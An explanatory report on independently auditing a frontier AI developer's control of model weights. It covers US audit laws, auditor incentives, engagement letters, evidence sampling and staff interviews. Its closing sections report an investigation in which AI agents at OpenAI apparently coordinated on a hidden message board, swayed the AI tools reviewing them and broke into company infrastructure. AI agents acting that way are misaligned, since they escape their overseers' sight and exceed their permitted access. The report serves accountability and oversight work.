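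According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually fill some of the gaps. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

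### What the state laws require

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

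Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with that section. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.

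Lawmakers added detail on auditors' qualifications after the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The final wording excludes most people, but it doesn't require expertise in security, so a firm that knows a great deal about dangerous model behaviour could qualify without having anyone who can read a permissions log. The law doesn't explicitly ban auditors from assessing controls they helped to design. It does require the report to disclose conflicts of interest, and a court might decide that large consulting fees amount to a financial interest.

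The audit covers security, but the developer largely writes the criteria. Each company must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The auditor checks whether the company has written the framework and follows it. The law doesn't define "unreleased", which could mean models that no customer can use yet or any model whose weights the company keeps secret. On the narrower reading, the security requirement would stop applying to Northmere's best-selling model on the day it went on sale.

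TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports the objection and the reply from the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, that boutique firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. How subjective the audit is will depend mostly on how the developer words its framework. If Northmere's framework contained criterion C2, an auditor could check every access grant for two approvals and an expiry time. If it committed Northmere only to "appropriate access controls", the auditor would have little to measure. With penalties of up to $3 million per violation, a cautious lawyer might recommend the vaguer text because a violation would be harder to establish.

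The auditor may see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The law gives no express right to interview staff or test a control, although an auditor could argue that auditing standards require both. This could be a serious gap. Chiodo says an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

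Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe any material deviations from the law, the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers may learn whether the auditor looked at access logs. The first reports may contain little about operating effectiveness, because the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to audit it.

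Illinois may also accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own law. The federal law would have to require comparable audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, but the conditions don't mention audits of security. One such bill before Congress, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

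Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws on AI auditors that California enacted in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. By this account, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Most leading US developers are based in California, so a firm that wants to assess their security should find out whether reviewing access lists and personnel files counts as an AI audit under AB 1405. Virginia has only commissioned a study of how to license auditors.

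New York's RAISE Act and California's earlier law on frontier developers, SB 53, do not require an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Who may audit | Against what | How often | With what access | Is the security of weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator the company picks | The company's own controls on its models | No interval set | Not specified | No |
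| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The law's requirements and the developer's framework | Yearly, from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary | Yes, for "unreleased" weights |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors only | Standards that working groups will set | No duty to hire one | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |
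| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | – | – |

Compulsory audits can also achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

### Licensed verifiers and the credit-rating objection

California's laws borrow from a larger proposal, in which governments would decide what outcomes AI developers have to achieve and license private companies, called independent verification organisations, to check them. Its best-known supporters are Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who set out a similar plan in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that obtained a certificate would be partly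 protected from lawsuits. Verifiers would compete for clients, which should encourage them to invent better and cheaper ways of measuring safety.

Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that this competition would reward lax verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. If one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, as the verifiers would. But a strict agency lost business at once, while a lax one faced penalties only years later, and those were too small to threaten its survival. Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government demands and to compete on speed and cost.

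Customers may not correct this. The buyer of a building wants strict fire rules because their own property would burn, but Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. This is especially plausible when the failure is a theft of model weights. If a terrorist group copied Northmere's model, the hospital that uses it might notice no change in its service.

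The proposal addresses lax verifiers, since a verifier can lose its licence if its clients fail to meet the government's standards. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers penalise developers without dropping them as clients, a power Scholl says Fathom's version lacks. That power would help a verifier that wants to be strict, but it would give a lenient one no reason to change.

Losing a licence is a serious threat only if the government finds out that standards have slipped. Slipping standards are hard to detect in security, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place and the developer may never notice. A government that judged verifiers by the thefts it knew about could take years to identify a bad one. Scholl blames this kind of delay for the conduct of the rating agencies.

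### Which safeguards would help

A safeguard has to overcome the assessor's financial incentive not to report a failure. As an invented example, suppose Northmere pays its assessor $1 million a year, of which $200,000 is profit, and would change firms after a failing result. An assessor that otherwise expects to keep the contract for five more years would lose $1 million in profit by reporting that C4 had failed.

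Liability alone is unlikely to outweigh what the assessor stands to lose by being honest. Scholl cites the $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, which is less than that loss. Courts could award far more to people harmed by a theft, but those people would have to prove that a stricter assessment would have prevented it. A major theft could also cause more damage than a small firm could pay for. The licensed-verifier plan would also weaken the effect of liability on developers, because a developer protected from lawsuits has less reason to want a strict assessor.

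Re-inspection makes discovery more likely and much faster. If a public body repeated one assessment in ten and always caught a hidden failure, a penalty above $10 million would make leniency unprofitable on average in this example. Document-based assessments are well suited to re-inspection because the records remain. A second team could draw a new sample from Northmere's 1,200 grants and compare its results with the first team's. It could not repeat an interview as exactly, because the manager would have had time to prepare better answers.

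Rotation reduces what the assessor has to lose. If a rule ended the contract after two more years, only $400,000 of profit would be at stake and the necessary penalty would fall to $4 million. A new firm may also notice problems the old one had learned to overlook. But Northmere would still choose each replacement and could look for a more lenient one. Frequent changes are also expensive when few firms have the skills and each needs months to understand a developer's systems.

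The threat of losing a licence works best on firms with many clients. An assessor with 20 contracts like Northmere's would risk $20 million in profit to protect $1 million. A boutique firm whose only licensed client was Northmere would lose no more than the contract it was trying to keep. There are few frontier developers, so many specialist assessors may be in that position. But regulators may hesitate to revoke a very large firm's licence. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying big accounting firms for fear of leaving too few of them.

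If a public body assigned next year's assessor regardless of this year's result, Northmere could no longer reward leniency with another contract. A developer could still offer the assessor consulting work or a job, so the rules would have to ban those as well.

Scholl points out that randomly assigning verifiers would end the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. That loss matters for tests of dangerous behaviour in models, because nobody yet knows the best method. It matters less for checking whether a former employee still has access, which auditors have known how to do for decades. For security assessments, random assignment with re-inspection therefore looks like the strongest answer to the credit-rating objection.

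Northmere could get part of the benefit without any new law by letting its insurer, or a group of its larger customers, choose the assessor and decide whether to keep it, while Northmere paid a fixed fee. The insurer would have its own money at risk if the assessor missed something, at least for the losses its policy covered.

### The engagement letter

The contract between the developer and the assessor, usually called an engagement letter, is the last chance to settle these matters before the developer knows what the assessor will find. Northmere's letter should contain at least these clauses.

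- The letter attaches criteria C1 to C5 and the full scope, with a date. If Northmere later removes anything, including the cloud host, the certificate has to mention the removal.
- The fee is fixed, and Northmere owes it whatever the result. If Northmere ends the work early, it pays for the whole assessment, so that it can't use an unpaid bill as a bargaining tool.
- The firm and each member of the team declare their shares in Northmere or its rivals, past work for them and any job offers. The firm confirms that it did not design or install any control in scope, and will not sell Northmere other services for two years afterwards.
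- The letter names the team members and their relevant experience, and Northmere can't veto a replacement except on stated security grounds.
- The assessor chooses which records to sample and which people to interview, and may speak to them without a manager in the room.
- Northmere gives written permission for the tests, including the attack in C5, and sets out where they must stop. Without such permission, an attempted break-in could be a crime.
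- The cloud host agrees in writing, before the assessment begins, to provide its records and staff for C4.
- Sensitive documents stay on Northmere's premises, but so does a sealed copy of the assessor's notes and samples, which an outside reviewer may open. A ban on all note-taking would protect Northmere's secrets and make re-inspection almost impossible.
- Northmere may correct factual errors and request the removal of details that would help an attacker. It may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable, and the assessor may state that a passage is missing and why. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators makes a similar distinction, but Chiodo and Edwards both distrust any right to redact. A neutral person whom both sides have named in the letter should therefore settle disputes.
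- If either side ends the engagement, the assessor may tell the next assessor and the insurer what it had found by then. Northmere could otherwise dismiss an assessor who was about to fail C4, hire another, and show its customers only the second result.

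## Examining documents, records and system settings

Once both sides have signed the engagement letter, Northmere will probably send its policies first, because it already has them and they make a good impression. But a company can write a policy the week before an assessor arrives. Records of what people did all year are harder to invent, especially if the assessor collects them directly from the system that created them.

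### Which evidence is hardest to stage

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for auditors of US public companies, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outsider above evidence from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained through someone else, and originals above copies. The standard doesn't govern security assessments, but these rules all favour evidence that the company had less chance to alter. The table applies the same idea to evidence about access to model weights, starting with the kind that is easiest to stage.

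| Evidence | How a developer could stage it | What it proves about design | What it proves about operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Write it just before the visit | What the control is meant to do, and any gaps in it | Nothing |
| Management statements | Tell the assessor what they hope to hear | Why the company chose this control | Very little without other evidence |
| Dated tickets and approvals | Fill in the missing ones afterwards | Which steps people follow in practice | That someone recorded an approval in the cases on file |
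| Export drawn by the developer | Delete rows before sending the file | The settings on the day of the export | What the system recorded, if the file is complete |
| Export drawn while the assessor watches | Query the wrong system, or tidy up the day before | The real settings at that moment | The same, with less chance of editing |
| Read-only access to logs | Switch off logging, or delete entries beforehand | Little, because logs don't contain reasons | Who did what, wherever logging was on |

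The order reflects only how hard each type of evidence is to fake. The assessor still needs the policy, because they can't tell from a log of 1,200 accesses whether the rule required one approval or two. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so forty well-written policies prove no more about last year's conduct than one.

Records from outside the company can be better evidence than anything in the table. Northmere's cloud host keeps its own log of who accessed the machines, and if the host sends that log directly to the assessor, Northmere has no chance to edit it. If the log comes through Northmere, the assessor should check whether anyone changed it, as the PCAOB standard requires of financial auditors.

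FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) similarly requires assessors of cloud services to examine the controls themselves: "don't simply review documentation or screenshots". The rules require two kinds of evidence. For example, a company that says it blocks certain traffic with a firewall has to show both that the firewall has the right settings and that the traffic is being stopped.

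Watching an export helps only if the assessor understands the query. A filter that drops inactive accounts, or a search that covers one of two storage systems, will produce a list that looks complete but isn't, even while the assessor watches. FedRAMP advises assessors to trace an important result back through the code to the source data. It warns that a green light on a dashboard can hide missing accounts or a manual step that nobody carried out.

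### Tracing access to the weights

Northmere's criterion C2 implies that only approved people can reach the weights. To check this, an assessor could start from the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind the CSA STAR certificate. The guidelines give the assessor a few steps to follow for each control in the Alliance's catalogue, including eighteen controls on identities and access.

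Under the script, the assessor should confirm that the company keeps an inventory of every identity that interacts with its training and deployment systems. The inventory should separate people, service accounts (which software uses to log in) and AI agents. The assessor should also check that automated pipelines don't create credentials that nobody manages.

Most access at Northmere is temporary, so the list needs both the year's 1,200 grants and every account that can reach the weights without a grant, such as those of storage administrators and the people who run backups. The list should also include anyone who can change permissions, since they could give themselves access.

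The assessor should check Northmere's list of accounts against a second source. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors test whether data from the company is accurate and complete, or test the company's own controls over that data. The Cloud Security Alliance has a good version of this step for models only, in which the assessor compares the company's model inventory with training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems before sampling. The script has no such step for accounts, so the assessor should borrow this one. The second source can be the storage system's log of every account that opened the weights, since each of those accounts should appear on Northmere's list.

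The assessor chooses which grants of access to examine and traces each one, looking for the reason, prior approval and 24-hour expiry that C2 requires. The assessor then checks the permissions system to confirm that the access ended.

To find accesses that were never approved, an assessor has to start from the access log and look for the approval behind each entry. An assessor who starts from the approvals and looks for the matching accesses can find sloppy approvals, but will miss any unapproved access.

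**The assessor should follow up every deviation.** Suppose the approval for one access grant is timestamped two hours after the engineer opened the weights. There may have been an emergency, the clocks on two systems may differ, or a manager may have approved a request from someone who had already opened the weights. The assessor has to find out which, because a wrong clock would cast doubt on every record from that system, while a careless manager would cast doubt mainly on the grants he approved. Northmere cannot substitute another grant for this one. It may fix the fault, but that doesn't change what happened in the period under assessment.

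The script tells the assessor to "verify" and "confirm" many things but rarely defines a pass, so two assessors could both follow it and reach different conclusions. For one control, which restricts the tools AI agents may use, the steps for model providers instead deal with users' consent to training and the removal of their records. An assessor who followed those steps literally would finish without checking any agent's permissions. The Alliance does tell auditors to use professional judgement, which they would need in cases like these.

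### How many grants to check

The script doesn't specify a sample size for access controls, although the strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on it. Suppose a share p of Northmere's grants breaks the rule, and the assessor picks n grants at random. Each pick looks clean with probability 1 − p, so all of them look clean with probability (1 − p)^n.

To rule out a given failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, the assessor needs a sample large enough that, at that rate, the probability of finding no failures is 5 per cent or less. For a failure rate of 5 per cent, this takes 59 clean cases, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048.

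| Clean cases, with no deviations | Deviation rate they rule out at 95% confidence | The same rate as a number of Northmere's 1,200 grants |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 11% | about 135 |
| 59 | 5% | 60 |
| 299 | 1% | 12 |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same rates. The formula assumes a very large population, so it slightly overstates how many cases are needed at Northmere, where 264 clean cases would be enough to rule out a rate of 1 per cent.

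If one of the 59 grants is improper, the true rate of improper grants could be nearly 8 per cent. To rule out a rate of 5 per cent despite one improper grant, the assessor would have had to plan for a sample of 93.

Random samples are good at detecting carelessness, which leaves errors in many places, but a thief may need only one improper grant. If exactly one of the 1,200 grants is improper, a sample of 59 has about a 5 per cent chance of including it. The assessor would have to check 1,140 grants to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Even if twelve grants were improper, a sample of 59 would include none of them more than half the time. If each of the 150 people had eight grants, about 100 people would have none in the sample.

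Checking all 1,200 is therefore better. The PCAOB standard suggests examining a whole population when the risk is significant and other methods are not enough, or when a computer can do the checking. Both conditions apply here. A short script can compare every approval time with the access log and flag any grant that lasted longer than 24 hours or that a person approved for themselves. FedRAMP likewise treats sampling as useful mainly where a full review would add little or isn't possible.

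A script can't check whether the written reason for a grant was true, so the assessor needs to read the reasons and ask about them, starting with the grants most likely to involve a theft. These might include night-time access, unusually large transfers, approvals given within seconds, pairs of colleagues who always approve each other, and access by people who resigned soon afterwards. If the assessor has guessed the right warning signs, this targeted sample is much more likely than a random sample to catch a deliberate breach. But it isn't a reliable guide to the average grant, and the PCAOB forbids auditors to project such results onto the whole population. The assessor should report the random and targeted results separately.

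A thief who never requested access to the weights would appear, if anywhere, in the logs of the machine he copied them from. The assessor therefore also has to ask which routes to the weights the company logs, who can delete the entries, and whether an alarm goes off when logging stops.

### Relying on earlier work

Northmere may point out that other people have already checked much of this. Its internal auditors may have reviewed access in the spring, and a security firm may have tried to break in last year. Using their work saves time and exposes fewer of Northmere's secrets, but any mistakes they made carry over into the assessment.

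Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, and they usually have better access than any visiting auditor. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that in-house auditors are best suited to sensitive material, but that to outsiders their work may look like the company assessing itself. They favour a mixed arrangement, in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists.

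An assessor can reasonably use an internal audit that covered the same systems and months, if the internal auditors did not run the control and kept their evidence. The assessor should then repeat part of the audit from the original logs. Suppose the internal auditors passed 60 access grants and the assessor rechecks ten at random. If 12 of the 60 results were wrong, the assessor would find no errors only about 9 per cent of the time. Rechecking grants from the list won't show whether the list was complete, so the assessor has to check that as well.

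What the earlier audit covered matters as much as its quality. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures but left known weaknesses unpatched until attackers used them. An audit of Equifax's committees and paperwork might have been accurate without helping anyone judge whether its servers were safe.

A penetration-test report is most useful for the weaknesses it describes. If the testers got in, the assessor can check whether Northmere closed the hole they used and whether anyone retested it. If they failed, the assessor needs the full report rather than the one-page summary, to learn where they started, how long they had and what was off limits. A test of the public website doesn't show whether the weight store is secure, and a test from March may not apply to a network that Northmere rebuilt in June.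 If these limits leave C5 unanswered, Northmere needs a new test.

Developers also assess themselves, and an outsider can check that work without redoing it from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, calls this confirmatory assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and describes three forms of it. The paper is about tests of models and their safeguards, but the methods also apply fairly well to security audits.

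| Form | What the outsider does | What it could find at Northmere | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Repeats selected tests, often those with surprising or borderline results | A query for the access list that gives a different answer the second time | Anything the original test never covered |
| Methodology review | Asks whether the test measures what it claims to | An access review that counted employees but not contractors | Mistakes in carrying out the test |
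| Holistic review | Follows the argument from the evidence to the conclusion | A claim that nobody stole the weights, based only on a lack of alarms | Differences between the documents and the working system |

Replication is the most valuable of the three for access controls, because the other two leave the developer's data largely unchecked. It is also much easier here than in model testing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a model evaluation can take a lot of computing power and that models don't always give the same answer twice. Rerunning a query on last year's access log takes minutes and should give the same answer every time.

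Some outside reviews don't examine the underlying evidence. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models rested mainly on the company's answers about a detailed set of assumptions, according to Gomez and colleagues. They present this as a way to involve outsiders without showing them the most sensitive material. It can be a sensible compromise for secrets that nobody outside may see, but it would be too weak for an access list, since the PCAOB holds that questioning a company's staff is not enough by itself to conclude that a control works.

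### Grading from public documents

Outsiders without any access can still compare what developers promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Information security was only one part of the assessment. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, with lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider".

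Anthropic scored highest overall with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51, so the low marks are partly due to companies not doing what their rivals already do. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues' study couldn't show whether the companies did what they had written. A company with strong habits could score badly because its document was thin, and a company could score well on promises it didn't keep. For example, the researchers note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual public report, despite committing to share its evaluation results. They also couldn't judge whether a promised process was any good. A company could earn marks for promising an outside audit and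 then hire an incompetent auditor. The researchers say that judging quality would take internal documents and data on whether the measures work.

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit because their frameworks don't provide for it, but they may still have internal auditors. Rankings also depend heavily on which documents a study counts. This study gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but another project that looked at more than the frameworks gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

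Public grading has an advantage over a confidential assessment because outsiders can check the scores. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. They also disclosed that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and readers can check G42's scores too. Northmere's customers could use the same method to spot promises too vague for any assessor to test, but not to find out whether any of the 1,200 grants had a second approval.

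### When the records mislead

An incomplete list is the most damaging fault because every later step depends on the list. Northmere might leave out contractors because a different department pays them, and a sample with no faults would then be evidence only about employees. To look for such gaps, the assessor can take a few names from contractors' invoices or the data centre's door log and check whether those who can reach the weights are on the list.

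Staff may also prepare evidence for the visit. For example, a manager who notices missing approvals in October can add them before the assessor arrives in November. Ticket systems often store the time an entry was made separately from the date a person typed, so the assessor should ask for the edit history. Three hundred approvals entered in the fortnight before a visit would need a convincing explanation. Waiting until arrival to choose which months to examine also helps. Watching staff at work doesn't solve the problem, because people may be more careful with an assessor in the room.

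These checks catch hasty tidying more easily than organised fraud. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors depend more on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and they can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. An assessor who works mainly from Northmere's own records should therefore not claim to have ruled out fraud by its management.

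Undocumented systems are hard to find by examining documents. A research team may have copied the weights to an old cluster for an experiment and forgotten about the copy. The inventory and the access reviews would omit it, and all the documents would still be consistent with one another. Somebody pays for the storage the copy takes up, so the assessor can look for it by comparing invoices from cloud and hardware suppliers with the list of copies that C1 requires, and asking about any machine that isn't on the list.

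Two records may also agree only because they share a source. If Northmere's access list and personnel list both come from its staff directory, a person missing from the directory will be missing from both lists. A better comparison uses records that different people keep for different reasons, such as payroll, the host's logs and the door log.

Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many accounts are missing from both, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose that Northmere's list has 150 accounts, a list from the host's logs has 120, and 114 accounts are on both. The host's list therefore includes 76 per cent of the accounts on Northmere's. If it includes the same share of all accounts, the total is about 158. The two lists together contain 156, so about two accounts are probably missing from both. If both lists came from the same directory, they would match perfectly,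 and the estimate would be zero however many accounts the directory had left out.

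## Interviewing staff

Interviews are the easiest way to find undocumented systems that hold model weights. A researcher who copied Northmere's weights to an old cluster probably remembers doing it, even if there is no record of the copy. Interviews also show how people actually do a job that the policy covers in one sentence, and which exceptions have become so routine that nobody thinks of them as exceptions. For example, engineers who share a password on busy nights don't fill in the approval forms, so an assessor won't learn about the sharing from those forms.

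Staff interviews are weak evidence that a control worked. Even an honest manager may be mistaken about what happens, and an engineer can usually speak only for his own team. People forget things, and Northmere's lawyers may have coached them. Nobody can confirm from memory that all 1,200 access grants had a second approval. If 20 people say they know of no unlisted copy of the weights, there may still be one known only to people the assessor didn't interview.

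### Whom to ask, and what

The assessor should choose interviewees from payroll records and contractors' invoices, since a list from Northmere would probably contain its best-prepared people. Most should have jobs that involve the model weights, and they should include the engineers who use the weights as well as the managers who write the rules. The assessor should also try to interview recent leavers, because they know the systems and no longer depend on Northmere for a salary. Some may hold a grudge or still own shares, so the assessor should check their statements as carefully as anyone else's.

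The assessor should pick the rest at random, to reach people whom nobody thought to prepare. But random selection is a poor way to find a secret that few people know. If five of the 150 people with access to the weights know about the old cluster, 15 random interviews have only a 41 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 30 interviews have a 68 per cent chance. The assessor is much more likely to learn about it by interviewing someone who administers old clusters.

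A manager who is asked "How do you approve access?" may just recite the policy. "Who was the last person you approved, and why did they need it?" is a better question because the assessor can look up the answer. The table gives similar questions for other roles.

| Interviewee | Question about a real case | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Access manager | Which request did you last turn down? | The ticket and its edit history |
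| Research engineer | What did you do the last time you needed the weights in a hurry? | Access logs |
| Storage administrator | Where did you last restore a backup? | Backup logs and hardware invoices |
| Security staff on night duty | What set off the last alarm, and whom did you call? | Alarm and phone records |
| Technician at the cloud host | What happened to the last failed disk you replaced? | The host's disposal records |
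| Recent leaver | Which of your accounts still worked after your last day? | Login records |

The assessor then asks the person to demonstrate the task on their own screen, stopping before any step that opens the weights. When describing their work, people often leave out steps they no longer notice, such as running a saved command that skips the request form. The assessor can see these steps during the demonstration.

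Colleagues who do the same job should answer the same questions separately, preferably on the same day so that they have little time to discuss the questions with each other. Small differences between their accounts are normal. Identical phrases suggest rehearsal, though they may only mean that everyone took the same training course.

After each interview, the assessor lists the important statements and looks for a record that would confirm or contradict each one. A statement without a record can justify further enquiries, but it shouldn't be the basis for a pass. A good last question in an interview is "What would you check if you were the assessor?", because staff often know where the weak points are.

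### When a manager, an engineer and a log disagree

Northmere's access manager says that nobody opened the weights without prior approval this year. In a separate interview, an on-call engineer says that about once a month, when a training run crashes at night, he and his colleagues use a shared recovery account. The account bypasses the approval system because it is older than that system. It reads the weights from the backup system, which keeps its own log. The assessor, who had checked only the main storage log, asks for the backup log and finds that the recovery account opened the weights 31 times.

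The assessor now has three counts of the sessions: none, about 12 and 31. The manager's seniority doesn't make her count correct, and the log's count may also be wrong because some of its entries may come from software. The next step is to compare the 31 logged sessions with the job scheduler, the crash reports and the on-call rota.

| Sessions | What the other records show | Likely explanation |
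|---|---|---|
| 17 | The scheduler started a backup test at the same minute | Software, with nobody logged in |
| 12 | A training run had just crashed and an engineer was on call | The repairs that the engineer described |
| 2 | No crash and no scheduled job | Unknown |

The manager was probably honest, since requests that bypass her system never reach her. But she is responsible for the control, so her not knowing about the bypass is itself a weakness. The 12 repairs are deviations from C2 even though everyone involved meant well.

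The two unexplained sessions matter most. The log shows when they happened but not who logged in, because several people share the account. The assessor should find out which computers made the connections, check who was in the building and question each person who knew the password. Until someone explains those sessions, the assessor can't rule out either an unrecorded repair or a theft. Without the engineer's remark, the assessor might never have asked for the backup log.

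### Six days at OpenAI

This kind of work takes repeated visits, as the outside investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back in early August, partly because they had questions about how staff had compiled the data, and again in mid-August to give them a fuller dataset.

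The researchers worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a hidden message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected more data on request. The second and third visits are a good reason to ask staff at the start how they produced each dataset and what they left out.

The researchers misread some of the records even when they could examine them directly. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they could read the logs only in the building and stayed until ten each night. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they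 understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

METR acknowledged that the data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The AI tools that did much of the reading were another weakness. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called them "very credulous" and said that the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed them, according to a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express. A confident manager can sway a human interviewer in the same way, which is another reason to check statements against records.

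OpenAI also set the scope, which ended on 13 July and left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought that break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the report's main findings.

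Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. They said the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Other developers have had similar control over publication. Each company that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

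A footnote in the July investigation's report is more worrying than the redactions. In it, the researchers admit that their judgement calls during drafting and redaction were affected by knowing that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, although they stand by their conclusions. They felt this pressure even though OpenAI paid them no fee and gave them only free use of its models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that independent researchers should lead such investigations or review them in depth. If that were routine, investigators would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

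### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Outside assessors depend on staff like Korbak, who had been the company's main technical contact for the METR investigation. Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

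Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers' public letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

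OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that all three had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full a company statement describing a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond anything described in the letter. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, said it forgives good-faith mistakes, and agreed with the letter's call to keep working with outside assessors.

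The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. They may also have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less outspoken. An assessor with access to the records could easily check some of the dispute. If Wang asked IT to remove her access, there may well be a ticket or message whose date would show whether she asked before or after the investigation began.

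Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

The dismissals damage interviews whichever side is right. The three former employees warned that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. An OpenAI engineer who gets a question from an outsider now has to guess whether answering would count as mishandling sensitive information, and the safest choice is to say very little.

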